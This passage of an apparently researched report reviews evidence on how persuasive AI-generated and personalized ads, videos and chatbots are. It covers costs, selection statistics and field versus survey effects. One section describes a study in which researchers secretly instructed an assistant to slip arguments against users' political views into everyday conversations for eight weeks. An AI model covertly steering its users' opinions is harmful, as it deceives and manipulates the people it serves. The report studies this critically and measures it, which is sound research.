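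In their first study, Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people compare personality-tailored product ads made by AI with ones made by human experts. The AI ads won 51.1% of the choices, which was not significantly more than half. In the second study, with 800 people, the ads used general appeals such as authority or popularity, and the AI ads won 59.1%. AI can therefore tailor ads as well as experts at far lower cost, but its quality advantage appeared only with general appeals. Both studies measured which ad people preferred, not whether it changed their minds.

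### Blending a voter's face into the candidate's

Generated video could also tailor what people see. The closest early test used still photographs. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar, Yee and Collins showed some participants pictures of politicians digitally blended with the participant's own face, and showed others the same politicians blended with a stranger's face. Both groups saw altered photographs, so the comparison isolates the effect of resemblance.

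In the first experiment, during the 2006 race for governor of Florida, a national sample compared the two candidates, whom few people outside the state knew. Participants strongly preferred the one whose face included some of their own features, without noticing the resemblance. The second experiment used George W. Bush and John Kerry a week before the 2004 presidential election. The resemblance did not sway strong partisans, but independents and weak partisans leaned toward the candidate who looked like them. In the third, with possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered much more than facial resemblance, though resemblance still helped politicians whom participants didn't know.

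So the technique works best for obscure candidates and uncommitted voters, as ordinary ads do. The experiments measured preferences right after people saw a photograph, often with little other information, whereas a real campaign would supply much more. A sender would also need a picture of each voter, and the sender's reputation could suffer badly if voters found out.

Most research on tailored images is at an earlier stage. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 28,454 images that promote behavior such as quitting smoking or doing yoga. 2,521 Koreans rated how strongly the images motivated them, and data on a viewer's personality and values helped a model predict that viewer's ratings. A system could use such predictions to choose or generate images, but the study did not test whether those images would change viewers' behavior.

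### How much campaign ads differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much ads differ in persuasive effect. The researchers analyzed an archive of 146 survey experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through a testing company, Swayable. More than 500,000 people watched one of 617 video ads or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but the archive includes every test that fits the study's criteria, so neither the company nor its clients could hold back disappointing results.

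Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread of the ads' true effects by subtracting the variation expected by chance from the variation in the test results. In 2018, ads raised support by an average of 2.27 points, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.42. In 2020, the average was 1.18 points (SD 0.47) for lower offices and 0.85 points (SD 0.34) for president. Averaged over these elections and two outcomes, vote choice and favorability, the SD was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in six is at least 50% more persuasive than the average ad.

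Nobody seems able to pick out those ads by looking at them. Research assistants recorded each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that scholars and consultants consider important, but hardly any feature predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. Campaign staff may do no better. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, progressive, highly political staffers mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters.

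Hewitt and colleagues simulated ad testing in Senate campaigns. They assumed that each ad costs $15,000 to produce, each test viewer costs $2.50, and a campaign that doesn't test spends $200 on advertising for each net vote. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on producing and testing alternative ads. This raised the net votes gained from 5,000 to 6,581 (32%) for a campaign with $1 million, and from 25,000 to 40,197 (61%) for one with $5 million. Large campaigns benefit most because they can afford more tests and then show the winning ad to more people.

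The simulation assumes that an ad that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better in the field. Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this assumption. It would be wrong if, for instance, the ads with the strongest immediate effects also faded fastest.

### The gain from picking the apparent best

A short calculation gives the value of testing more versions. Suppose the true effects of a campaign's ads follow a bell curve with an SD of τ, and each test result is the true effect plus a random error with an SD of σ. The results then have an SD of √(τ² + σ²), and the top result among k ads will on average be m(k) times that SD above the mean. Here m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1), which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

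Part of that lead is luck. On average, only the fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of it is real. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives the expected true advantage of the apparent winner over an average ad:

expected gain = τ × [τ / √(τ² + σ²)] × m(k)

The term in square brackets is the test's reliability, meaning the correlation between its results and the true effects. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a worthless one.

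Suppose the true SD is 0.5 points and the test error is 1 point. The reliability is then 0.45, so choosing the best-scoring of 10 versions gains about 0.34 points, and choosing the best-scoring of 100 gains about 0.56. Going from 100 to 1,000 versions adds only another 0.16. The winner of 10 would score 1.7 points above average in the test, five times its true advantage. A vendor who reports the winning ad's score from that test will therefore exaggerate the gain from testing, even if unintentionally.

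The next table repeats the calculation with the archive's estimates. It uses the spread among ads in the same experiment, which is somewhat smaller than the overall spread, because a campaign chooses among its own ads. The one-point test error is again an assumption, since Hewitt and colleagues' article does not give a typical error for each ad. An error of one point requires about 475 viewers per ad if support is near 50% and viewers' other answers predict it with a correlation of 0.9. The archive's tests averaged between 348 and 717. The 2018 analysis did not use viewers' other answers, so its error was probably larger and its gains smaller than the table shows.

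| Ads | Average effect | True SD among ads tested together | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 100 with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | – | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 2018 elections | 2.27 | 1.26 | 1.52 | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Lower offices, 2020 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| President, 2020 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The spreads are uncertain. For the presidential ads, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.10 to 0.48, so the gain from 100 versions could be between 0.02 and 0.52 points. For lower offices in 2020, the data are consistent with no differences among ads in the same experiment.

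These gains are relative to an average ad, but many campaigns already test a few ads and run the best. The archive has about four ads per experiment. With the illustrative figures, running the best of four gains 0.23 points, so moving from four versions to 100 adds 0.33. With the presidential spread, the same move adds 0.15, which is still a fifth of the effect of an ordinary ad. Choosing ads this way requires no knowledge of any individual voter.

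### When testing costs more than production

At the prices Hewitt and colleagues use, producing ten ads costs $150,000, and testing all ten, with 475 viewers per ad, costs about $11,900 in total. Generating the ads at $15.60 per version, the earlier figure for five attempts, costs $156 instead. The total falls by 93%, and nearly all the remaining cost is for viewers.

The lower cost matters most to small campaigns. A candidate with $200,000 for showing ads could not sensibly have spent $162,000 on making and testing ten of them, but a $12,000 test takes 6% of that budget. If the ads varied in persuasiveness as much as the 2020 presidential ads did, the one that tested best would be about 19% more persuasive than the average ad. The test would then pay for itself, provided that survey results carry over to real campaigns.

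Testing all thousand versions equally well would cost about $1.2 million, six times as much as showing the ad. The candidate could instead divide a fixed number of viewers among more versions, but each result would then be less accurate. The table shows the expected gains if the true SD is 0.5 points, with either 4,750 viewers (about $11,900) or ten times as many.

| Versions tested | Viewers per version, out of 4,750 | Gain with 4,750 viewers | Gain with 47,500 viewers |
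|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,188 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 475 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 238 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

With 4,750 viewers, the candidate should test about eight to ten versions. Testing a thousand would lose most of the possible gain, because the winner would be decided mostly by luck. Doubling the best possible gain, from about 0.35 to 0.70 points, would take ten times as many viewers. Dropping weak versions early would leave more viewers for testing the stronger ones. Ad platforms can compare versions on people who are seeing the ads anyway, but divergent delivery distorts those comparisons, and platforms record clicks rather than votes.

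An AI model could also stand in for some of the viewers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained model chose one. Choosing replies this way made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar, leaving less to choose from.

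The same problem could affect generated ads. The ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive came from 51 campaigns with different candidates, arguments and creative teams, and even those tested together were usually separate productions. A thousand versions of one script with different presenters and backgrounds may differ much less in their effects. If the SD of their true effects is 0.25 points instead of 0.5, the expected gain from choosing the top scorer of 100 in a test with a one-point standard error falls from 0.56 to 0.15 points.

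## Field tests of AI-generated and personalized ads

In most experiments on tailoring and selection, researchers paid people to read or watch a message. Companies have also tested generated ads on customers and other internet users, who are free to ignore them. Nearly all of these company tests measure clicks, and most use still images. The most direct test of personalized generated video took place in India on the messaging app WhatsApp.

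### The WhatsApp experiment

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with an online retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned 21,328 people on its customer list to get one of three ads: a personalized generated video, a personalized image with text, or a generic video.

The retailer's brand ambassador recorded 10 to 15 minutes of footage, which software turned into a digital avatar, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* The marketing staff controlled the avatar's scripts. For example, a customer who had bought dishwashing liquid saw the ambassador greet her by name and ask whether she had seen the new cleaner sheets. The videos invited customers who had not bought anything recently to return to the website, and invited people who had registered but never bought to switch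 to the brand. The personalized images followed the same strategy.

The table shows the share of people who clicked on each ad. Kapoor and Kumar report that the personalized video's share was 9.4 percentage points higher than the image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's. The image's figure is calculated from these two differences.

| Ad | Personalized | AI-generated | Click-through rate compared with the generic video |
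|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar video | Yes | Yes | +6.5 points |
| Image with text | Yes | No | −2.9 points |
| Generic video | No | No | – |

If the groups were of equal size, each difference has a margin of error of at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the gains. The messages went directly to the people on the list, which rules out divergent delivery. The gains were similar across customer segments and all three kinds of message.

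The relative size of the gains depends on how many people clicked on the other ads, and neither the paper's abstract nor the MIT brief gives those rates. If 10% clicked on the generic video, a gain of 6.5 points is a 65% rise, but if 40% did, it is a 16% rise. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* mistakenly reports the gains as 9.4% and 6.5% instead of 9.4 and 6.5 percentage points, which makes them look much smaller.

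The experiment shows that the personalized AI-generated videos worked better than the generic video, but not which of their features made the difference. A fourth group shown a generic AI-generated video would have separated the effect of personalization from that of the avatar. The generic video also carried a general brand message, while many of the personalized ones suggested a specific action, which gives customers a reason to click even if the video doesn't use their name.

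Novelty is another possible explanation, as Kapoor and Kumar acknowledge. IIM Ahmedabad's talk *Generative AI and Personalized Video Ads* (2023) covered their results in October 2023, when few customers would ever have received a video in which a spokesperson greeted them by name. Each person got only one ad, so the experiment can't show whether the tenth such video would still attract extra clicks.

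The people in the experiment were also already customers of the retailer, which had their names and purchase histories. A campaign that sends videos to strangers has less information about them, and they may be more suspicious of a speaker who seems to know them.

### What each extra click costs

Kapoor and Kumar estimate that having a celebrity record the template footage and building a high-quality avatar costs about $120,000, after which each personalized video costs about $1. Ten thousand videos would therefore cost about $130,000, or $13 each, and 100,000 would cost about $220,000, or $2.20 each. They base their claim that AI saves 90% on an estimate that having the celebrity record every video would cost about $120 per video.

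Without personalized AI video, most advertisers would send everyone the same generic video, since hardly any retailer would pay a celebrity to record 10,000 greetings. The generic video is therefore the right baseline for them, and it costs nothing extra to produce for each additional customer. For 100,000 customers, personalized videos would cost $100,000 more than the generic one, plus up to $120,000 for the avatar, and bring in 6,500 extra clicks. That is $15 to $34 per extra click, which is high for a seller of dishwashing liquid. The cost may not have fallen much since, because a dollar buys about 14 seconds of 720p video at Google's current price.

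### From clicks to purchases

Neither Kapoor and Kumar's abstract nor the MIT brief reports the ads' effect on purchases. An example with assumed numbers shows how small that effect could be.

Suppose the retailer sends the generic video to 100,000 customers, 20% of them click, and 2% of those who click buy something. That makes 400 purchases, or 0.4% of customers. This rate is realistic: electronics brands on one Indian sales network averaged 0.4% on WhatsApp, and the top quarter nearly 1.5%, according to Outlook Business' *D2C brands lean on WhatsApp to find new customers*. The personalized video raises the click-through rate to 26.5%, which adds 6,500 clicks, or 32.5%. The number of extra purchases depends on how many of the additional clickers buy.

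| Share of the additional clickers who buy | Extra purchases | Rise in the purchase rate | Relative rise | Generation cost per extra purchase, at $1 per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the same as other clickers | 130 | 0.130 points | 32.5% | $769 |
| 1%, half as many | 65 | 0.065 points | 16.3% | $1,538 |
| 0.2%, a tenth as many | 13 | 0.013 points | 3.3% | $7,692 |

The middle row is closest to the Google experiments that Johnson and colleagues analyzed, in which purchases and other conversions rose by about half as much as visits. If each purchase brings $10 in profit, 65 extra purchases bring $650, so the personalized videos would pay for themselves only if each cost less than two thirds of a cent. The last row describes an ad that people click mainly because they are curious how a company got a celebrity to say their name.

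Purchases could also rise by more than clicks, if a well-chosen product suggestion makes people who would have clicked anyway more likely to buy. Only sales data can show whether this happens, and the WhatsApp experiment was too small. Detecting the 65 extra purchases in the middle row would take about 160,000 people in each group, and the experiment had about 7,100. A large retailer could run a test of personalized video big enough to measure sales directly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized experiments at an online retail platform on whether AI-written text raised sales. One of them compared standardized human-written messages with a large, varied set of AI-written ones among 13.7 million consumers.

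### Generated images against human-made images

Unlike the WhatsApp experiment, field studies of still images compare how well AI-generated and human-made ads perform when neither is personalized.

The largest study uses data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites and gave its advertisers a free AI image maker in 2023. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, collected all English-language ads on the platform that summer, which were shown 16.4 billion times. They could not assign images at random, so they looked for sets of ads that one advertiser had created on the same day for the same product and campaign, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. They found 1,186 such sets, containing 4,633 ads.

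Across these sets, people clicked on ads with generated images 0.76% of the times they were shown and on the other ads 0.65% of the time, an advantage of 17% for generated images. But these totals mix different campaigns. If ads for gazebos get more clicks than ads for bank accounts, and gazebo sellers use more generated images, those images will seem to attract more clicks even if they make no difference. When Exner and colleagues compared ads within each set, the advantage disappeared. Ads with generated images got about 7% fewer clicks, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. After further adjustments, including for the wording and the look of the image, the estimate was 4% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

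Taboola's software still decided who saw each ad, so divergent delivery could have affected the comparison. Exner and colleagues think this matters less than on Meta's platforms, because Taboola has less data about people. They also found no significant difference in how often the platform showed the two kinds of ads, but this is weak evidence because the estimate was about 27% fewer daily showings for generated images and only just missed significance.

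They then had five people judge whether each image looked AI-generated. The table shows the raw click-through rates.

| Image | Looked human-made, or raters were unsure | Looked AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The comparison within sets gave similar results for generated images. Generated images that looked definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks than human-made images that looked equally authentic. This advantage shrank as images looked more artificial and disappeared slightly past the middle of the scale, where the average generated image was. In a later presentation of the study, also called *AI in disguise*, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues add that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

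People may have avoided these ads for reasons other than suspecting AI. Nobody randomized how artificial the images looked, and raters were more likely to think an image was AI-generated if it had garish colors or visible text. Such images may put people off regardless of how they were made. Human-made images that looked artificial had the lowest raw click rates, which supports this explanation. But after adjustments, looking artificial was clearly linked to a lower click rate only among AI-generated images, which fits the suspicion explanation better.

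For campaigns that aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues also checked how often a click led to a conversion. The odds of conversion after a click were 18% higher with generated images, with an interval from 5% lower to 46% higher, so these images don't seem to have attracted visitors who were much less likely to convert. But this is weak evidence on whether extra clicks lead to purchases, because on average the generated images attracted no extra clicks.

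A smaller study by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose found a clear advantage for fully AI-generated ads. It compared still product images on Google's display network, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. The click-through rate was 3.73% for human experts' ads and 4.44% for fully generated ads, according to Dataiads' *Impact of visual generative AI on advertising effectiveness 2025*. That is a gain of 0.71 percentage points, or 19%. If Google's software chose the viewers of each ad as it normally does, part of the gain could come from differences in who saw the ads.

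NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made by human experts and then modified by AI did no better than the originals. The researchers think the existing design limited what the AI could do. If the same is true of video, a campaign will gain little from making a thousand versions of one finished ad by swapping the presenter or background. The researchers also found that telling people that AI was used reduced clicks by 31.5%, which would more than cancel the 19% gain.

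### How much of the gain comes from choosing

The largest reported advantage comes from a system that chose images by their predicted success. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Daviet and Nishimura (2026) used it to generate background images for an outdoor activities company's ads. The system combined an image generator with two predictive models, one for how well an image would perform and one for whether it would suit the brand. It learned which images to try next from the results of test ads.

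In a live Instagram campaign, the system's images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026). A second AI system, which chose images only for their beauty, reached 0.78%, 20% higher than the designer's rate. Choosing images for performance raised the rate by a further 26%. This fits the earlier calculation of the gain from picking the best of many versions.

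In a second test 18 months later, the system's images, chosen without retraining, had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's human-designed campaign at the time. The system's lead over human designers had fallen from 51% to 4%, though INFORMS presents the result as proof that the system's knowledge lasts. The company may have had better human-made ads by then, or the first designer may have been unusually easy to beat. Both tests involved the same company, so they give little idea of the gain another advertiser could expect.

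### Generated video against human-made commercials

The main comparison that used video favored human-made ads. For *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), the market research firm Ipsos and Syracuse University started with ten 30-second commercials for major brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. They chose only commercials from before 2021 to make sure that none were made with AI, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026).

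Google's Gemini inferred from each commercial the instructions a creative team might have received, such as the audience, main message and tone. It then developed a new concept from those instructions and wrote a list of shots, which OpenAI's Sora 2 used to generate a new ad. Nobody edited the ads, although some took several attempts.

Ipsos showed the 20 ads to 3,000 Americans in a setting designed to be as distracting as ordinary viewing. Its index of short-term sales combines how well people remember the ad and its brand with how much the ad changes which brand they would choose. Its index of long-term effects uses changes in people's relationship with the brand. Ipsos did not observe purchases.

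The human-made ads scored 14% higher on the short-term index and 17% higher on the long-term one. According to Syracuse University, the human-made ads scored 11 points above Ipsos's benchmark on the short-term index, and the generated ads scored 5 points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the human-made ads scored 17% higher than the generated ads, and the generated ads scored 14% lower than the human-made ones, so Ipsos may have reported how much lower the generated ads scored as how much higher the human-made ads did. Most viewers did not recognize the generated ads as AI-made, though the two accounts differ on how many were at least somewhat confident that AI had made the ad they saw. Ipsos puts the share at 25%, while Syracuse puts it at 13%, the same as for human-made ads.

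Ten pairs of ads is a small sample, even if many people watch each ad. If the gap between a brand's two ads had a standard deviation of 25 index points across brands, the 95% interval for an average gap of 16 points would run from about −2 to 34. One very successful commercial can also noticeably raise the human average, and the emotional holiday ad for Chewy, a pet supply company, scored highest of all 20. The two Cheerios ads both scored near the top of Ipsos's database. Generated ads did best when they simply presented a problem and a product that solved it, and worst when they needed a story or a strong point of view.

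### Why the video test and the click studies disagree

A click shows that an ad made someone curious at that moment, even if they soon forget the brand. Ads score higher on Ipsos's index when people remember the brand, whether or not they want to click. An odd or striking generated ad could therefore get many clicks and still score poorly on the index.

The human-made ads also differed in quality. Ipsos used professional commercials for large brands, while many of Taboola's advertisers are much smaller. Exner and colleagues found that smaller and less experienced advertisers gained relatively more from generated images. Companies that buy ads to bring people to pages full of other ads did worse with generated images than with their own, perhaps because they had spent years learning what gets clicks. AI may make better ads than inexperienced advertisers but worse ads than experts, which would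 reconcile the studies.

The older commercials may have had an unfair advantage in the Ipsos test, since some viewers could have seen them before. The Sora 2 ads were also not edited by humans or selected for predicted sales, whereas Daviet and Nishimura's system gained much of its advantage from selection. A company that used AI well would probably get better results than these ten ads did.

A higher index score also doesn't prove that an ad sells more. Ipsos has checked its index against more than 1,000 estimates from marketing mix models, which estimate an ad's effect from how sales and advertising move together over time. High-scoring ads had an average sales index of 121 in these estimates, compared with 77 for low-scoring ads. But these models usually lack a randomized control group, and the Facebook experiments showed that estimates made without one can be far from the truth. Ipsos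 also sells ad testing, so it has an interest in finding that creative quality matters.

Even if the human advantage is real, it may not be worth paying for. An ad that worked 14% better than the median one in Gordon and colleagues' Facebook experiments would bring in about three more purchases or sign-ups per 100,000 viewers. At a profit of $30 each, a human-made commercial that cost $100,000 more than a generated one would have to reach about 120 million people to recover the extra cost. Unlike a local shop, a national brand can do that, especially if the ad also has long-term effects.

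### No field test has measured votes

As of early December 2026, no published field experiment appears to have measured how personalized AI-generated video affects votes or political attitudes. The click studies can't substitute for such an experiment, because a voter may click on a video of a candidate saying the voter's name just to find out how the campaign made it.

In a survey experiment, Wack and Parry (2025) tested AI-generated political ads with avatars from either the viewer's own ethnic group or another one. The ads with matching avatars mobilized more support and met less skepticism, even when they were labeled as synthetic. This suggests that a presenter's appearance can matter, but a campaign could get the same effect by hiring a few different actors.

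The closest field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), used conversations with AI instead of video. Its low enrollment shows why a precise test would be hard to run. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. To detect a video that works 20% better than an ordinary ad, a study would need about 380,000 people in each of two groups, even if it surveyed them before and after. At the same enrollment rate, recruiting them would take about 850 million invitations, several times the number of voters in the United States.

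A study that asked for two short surveys instead of eight weeks of participation could probably recruit a larger share of voters. It could also test only for a large effect, such as twice the effect of the ordinary ad, and would then need about 15,000 people in each group.

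## From paid participants to ordinary use: evidence from AI conversations

Text chatbots that argue with people provide the best evidence on how much AI persuasion survives in everyday life. Conversation has produced the largest effects of any form of AI persuasion tested, so it is a demanding benchmark for video. In one experiment, researchers measured a chatbot's effects both on paid survey participants and over weeks of everyday use. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for video ads.

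### How far conversation moves a captive audience

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate in three national elections. Americans whose chatbot supported Donald Trump ended up 2.9 points closer to him, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those whose chatbot supported Kamala Harris. In Canada and Poland, the gap between the two groups was about 10 points. Each gap combines the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of one chatbot compared with none is probably about half as large. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

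In the American experiment of 2,306 participants, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the Harris chatbot than after talking to the Trump one. Half of that gap, about 1.5 points, is twice the effect of one extra presidential ad in 2016. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn that such comparisons are unreliable because participants and settings differ between studies. On a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs, chatbots arguing for and against it left people without extreme views 23 points apart. Only 193 people took part in that comparison, but ordinary ads also have larger effects in referendums than in presidential races.

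Conversation also persuades better than a written message from the same model. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, dialogue moved opinions more than a 200-word text did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The average dialogue lasted nine minutes, while 200 words take about one minute to read, so some of the advantage may come from the extra material.

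A contest between AI and expert humans supports that explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid elite debaters, including four world champions, to research policy issues and argue about them with British participants by text. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more.

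This lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. The restricted version averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Lin and colleagues also found that the chatbots were less persuasive when told to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the two sides shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that an instruction to use facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its average effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

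### What a one-way video lacks

An ad can't answer an objection or find out which argument a viewer cares about, and it has room for far less information than a conversation. In the contest with the debaters, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 150 words a minute, that would take nearly 13 minutes to say aloud, while a 30-second script has 75 words.

Video still does well when people have to watch it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. On a five-point scale, the video raised support for such policies by 0.35 points and the chatbot by 0.36. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.20 and 0.21. The researchers had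 picked this video because it had worked unusually well before, but in a second experiment, ordinary campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds also did about as well as a chatbot.

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversations with four newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The video had about two thirds of the conversations' effect, close to the ratio of static text to dialogue in the British experiments. A single video can't represent all ads, but the result suggests that the lack of dialogue reduces the effect on a captive audience by perhaps a third. All these figures come from people whom researchers paid for their attention.

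### Eight weeks of everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

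For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The others used the assistant without this instruction for the same eight weeks, and 632 of them were due to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey, as in a typical survey experiment.

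The researchers tried to give the covert arguments a good chance. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday questions about work and money. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, but the assistant had raised the subject in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

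| Outcome, in the direction the AI argued | Eight weeks of covert arguments (95% interval) | One open conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Position on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert arguments. Poor arguing ability can't explain the difference, because the assistant's two models had moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in open conversations before the launch.

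Timing makes the gap look larger than it is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the rate seen in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month, four times the covert effect. Velez and his co-authors had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have measured the remaining effect directly, but they canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

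Although these remarks were brief, participants in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased, by 0.12 SD, and were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.11 SD.

### Rare exposure and weaker content

Some participants never met a covert argument, and those who did met a weak one. The researchers separated these causes by dividing the average effect by the share of people the arguments reached. The 60% includes people who heard only a neutral or hedged mention. Among those who answered the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points:

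0.034 SD / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

This is the estimated effect on the people reached, assuming the instruction affected no one else. It is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The gap therefore combines a factor of about two from rare exposure and a factor of about five from the weaker effect on those reached. The factor of five is uncertain because the interval for the 0.068 runs from 0.00 to 0.14.

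Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. More of these short remarks did not increase the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often openings for them would arise. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

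The effect probably faded over time, which would explain part of the fivefold difference. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. But these people used the assistant differently from the rest, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### How much of the gap applies to video

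The factor of two for rare exposure is too large for paid video. The assistant depended on a user bringing up a suitable subject, while an advertiser can pay to show viewers a video. In the median Facebook experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad at least once, which reduces the average effect by a factor of only 1.3. A propagandist who posts videos without paying for placement may reach far fewer than half of the intended viewers.

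The factor of five doesn't apply directly to video either, because much of it came from secrecy. The assistant could slip in only a sentence or two, while a video ad can argue openly throughout, and the same video can run in a survey and in a feed. But with video, too, persuasive effects fade and the audience isn't captive. Even when an advertiser stops viewers from skipping an ad, they can mute it or look away.

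Nobody has measured this loss of attention well. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of its survey effect a non-skippable YouTube ad would have in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If 14% is right, an ad that adds 0.7 points in a survey would add 0.1 points in ordinary viewing. That is close to the average of 0.13 points in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, but the experts probably knew those results, so the agreement only weakly supports their estimate.

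Even after such a loss, a video could win over more people than a chatbot, because few people accept an invitation to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 users, and in 73 conversations the user sent more than one message. If each of those conversations had the 20.3-point effect of the newer models, the policy would gain about 15 supporters. Showing the short video to all 8,253 users would gain about 156 supporters if it kept 14% of its survey effect, but only 11 if it kept 1%, the most pessimistic estimate.

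The loss of attention also shrinks the advantage of a better video. Suppose a generated ad is 20% more persuasive than the ordinary one, and both keep 14% of the effect they had in the survey. The generated ad's advantage falls from 0.14 percentage points to 0.02, or about 400 of the candidate's two million voters. It is still 20% more persuasive, but a field experiment would need about 100 million people in each group to detect the difference.

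The two ads might not lose the same share. A striking generated video could hold viewers who would have ignored the ordinary ad, or it could drive away people who recognize it as AI-made. Survey experiments miss both effects. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the total effect of digital content depends on both how many people it reaches and how much it persuades each one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who cite the essay, add that content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness. If so, generated video may gain more by attracting viewers than by being more persuasive to each viewer.

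### Changing minds and getting people to act

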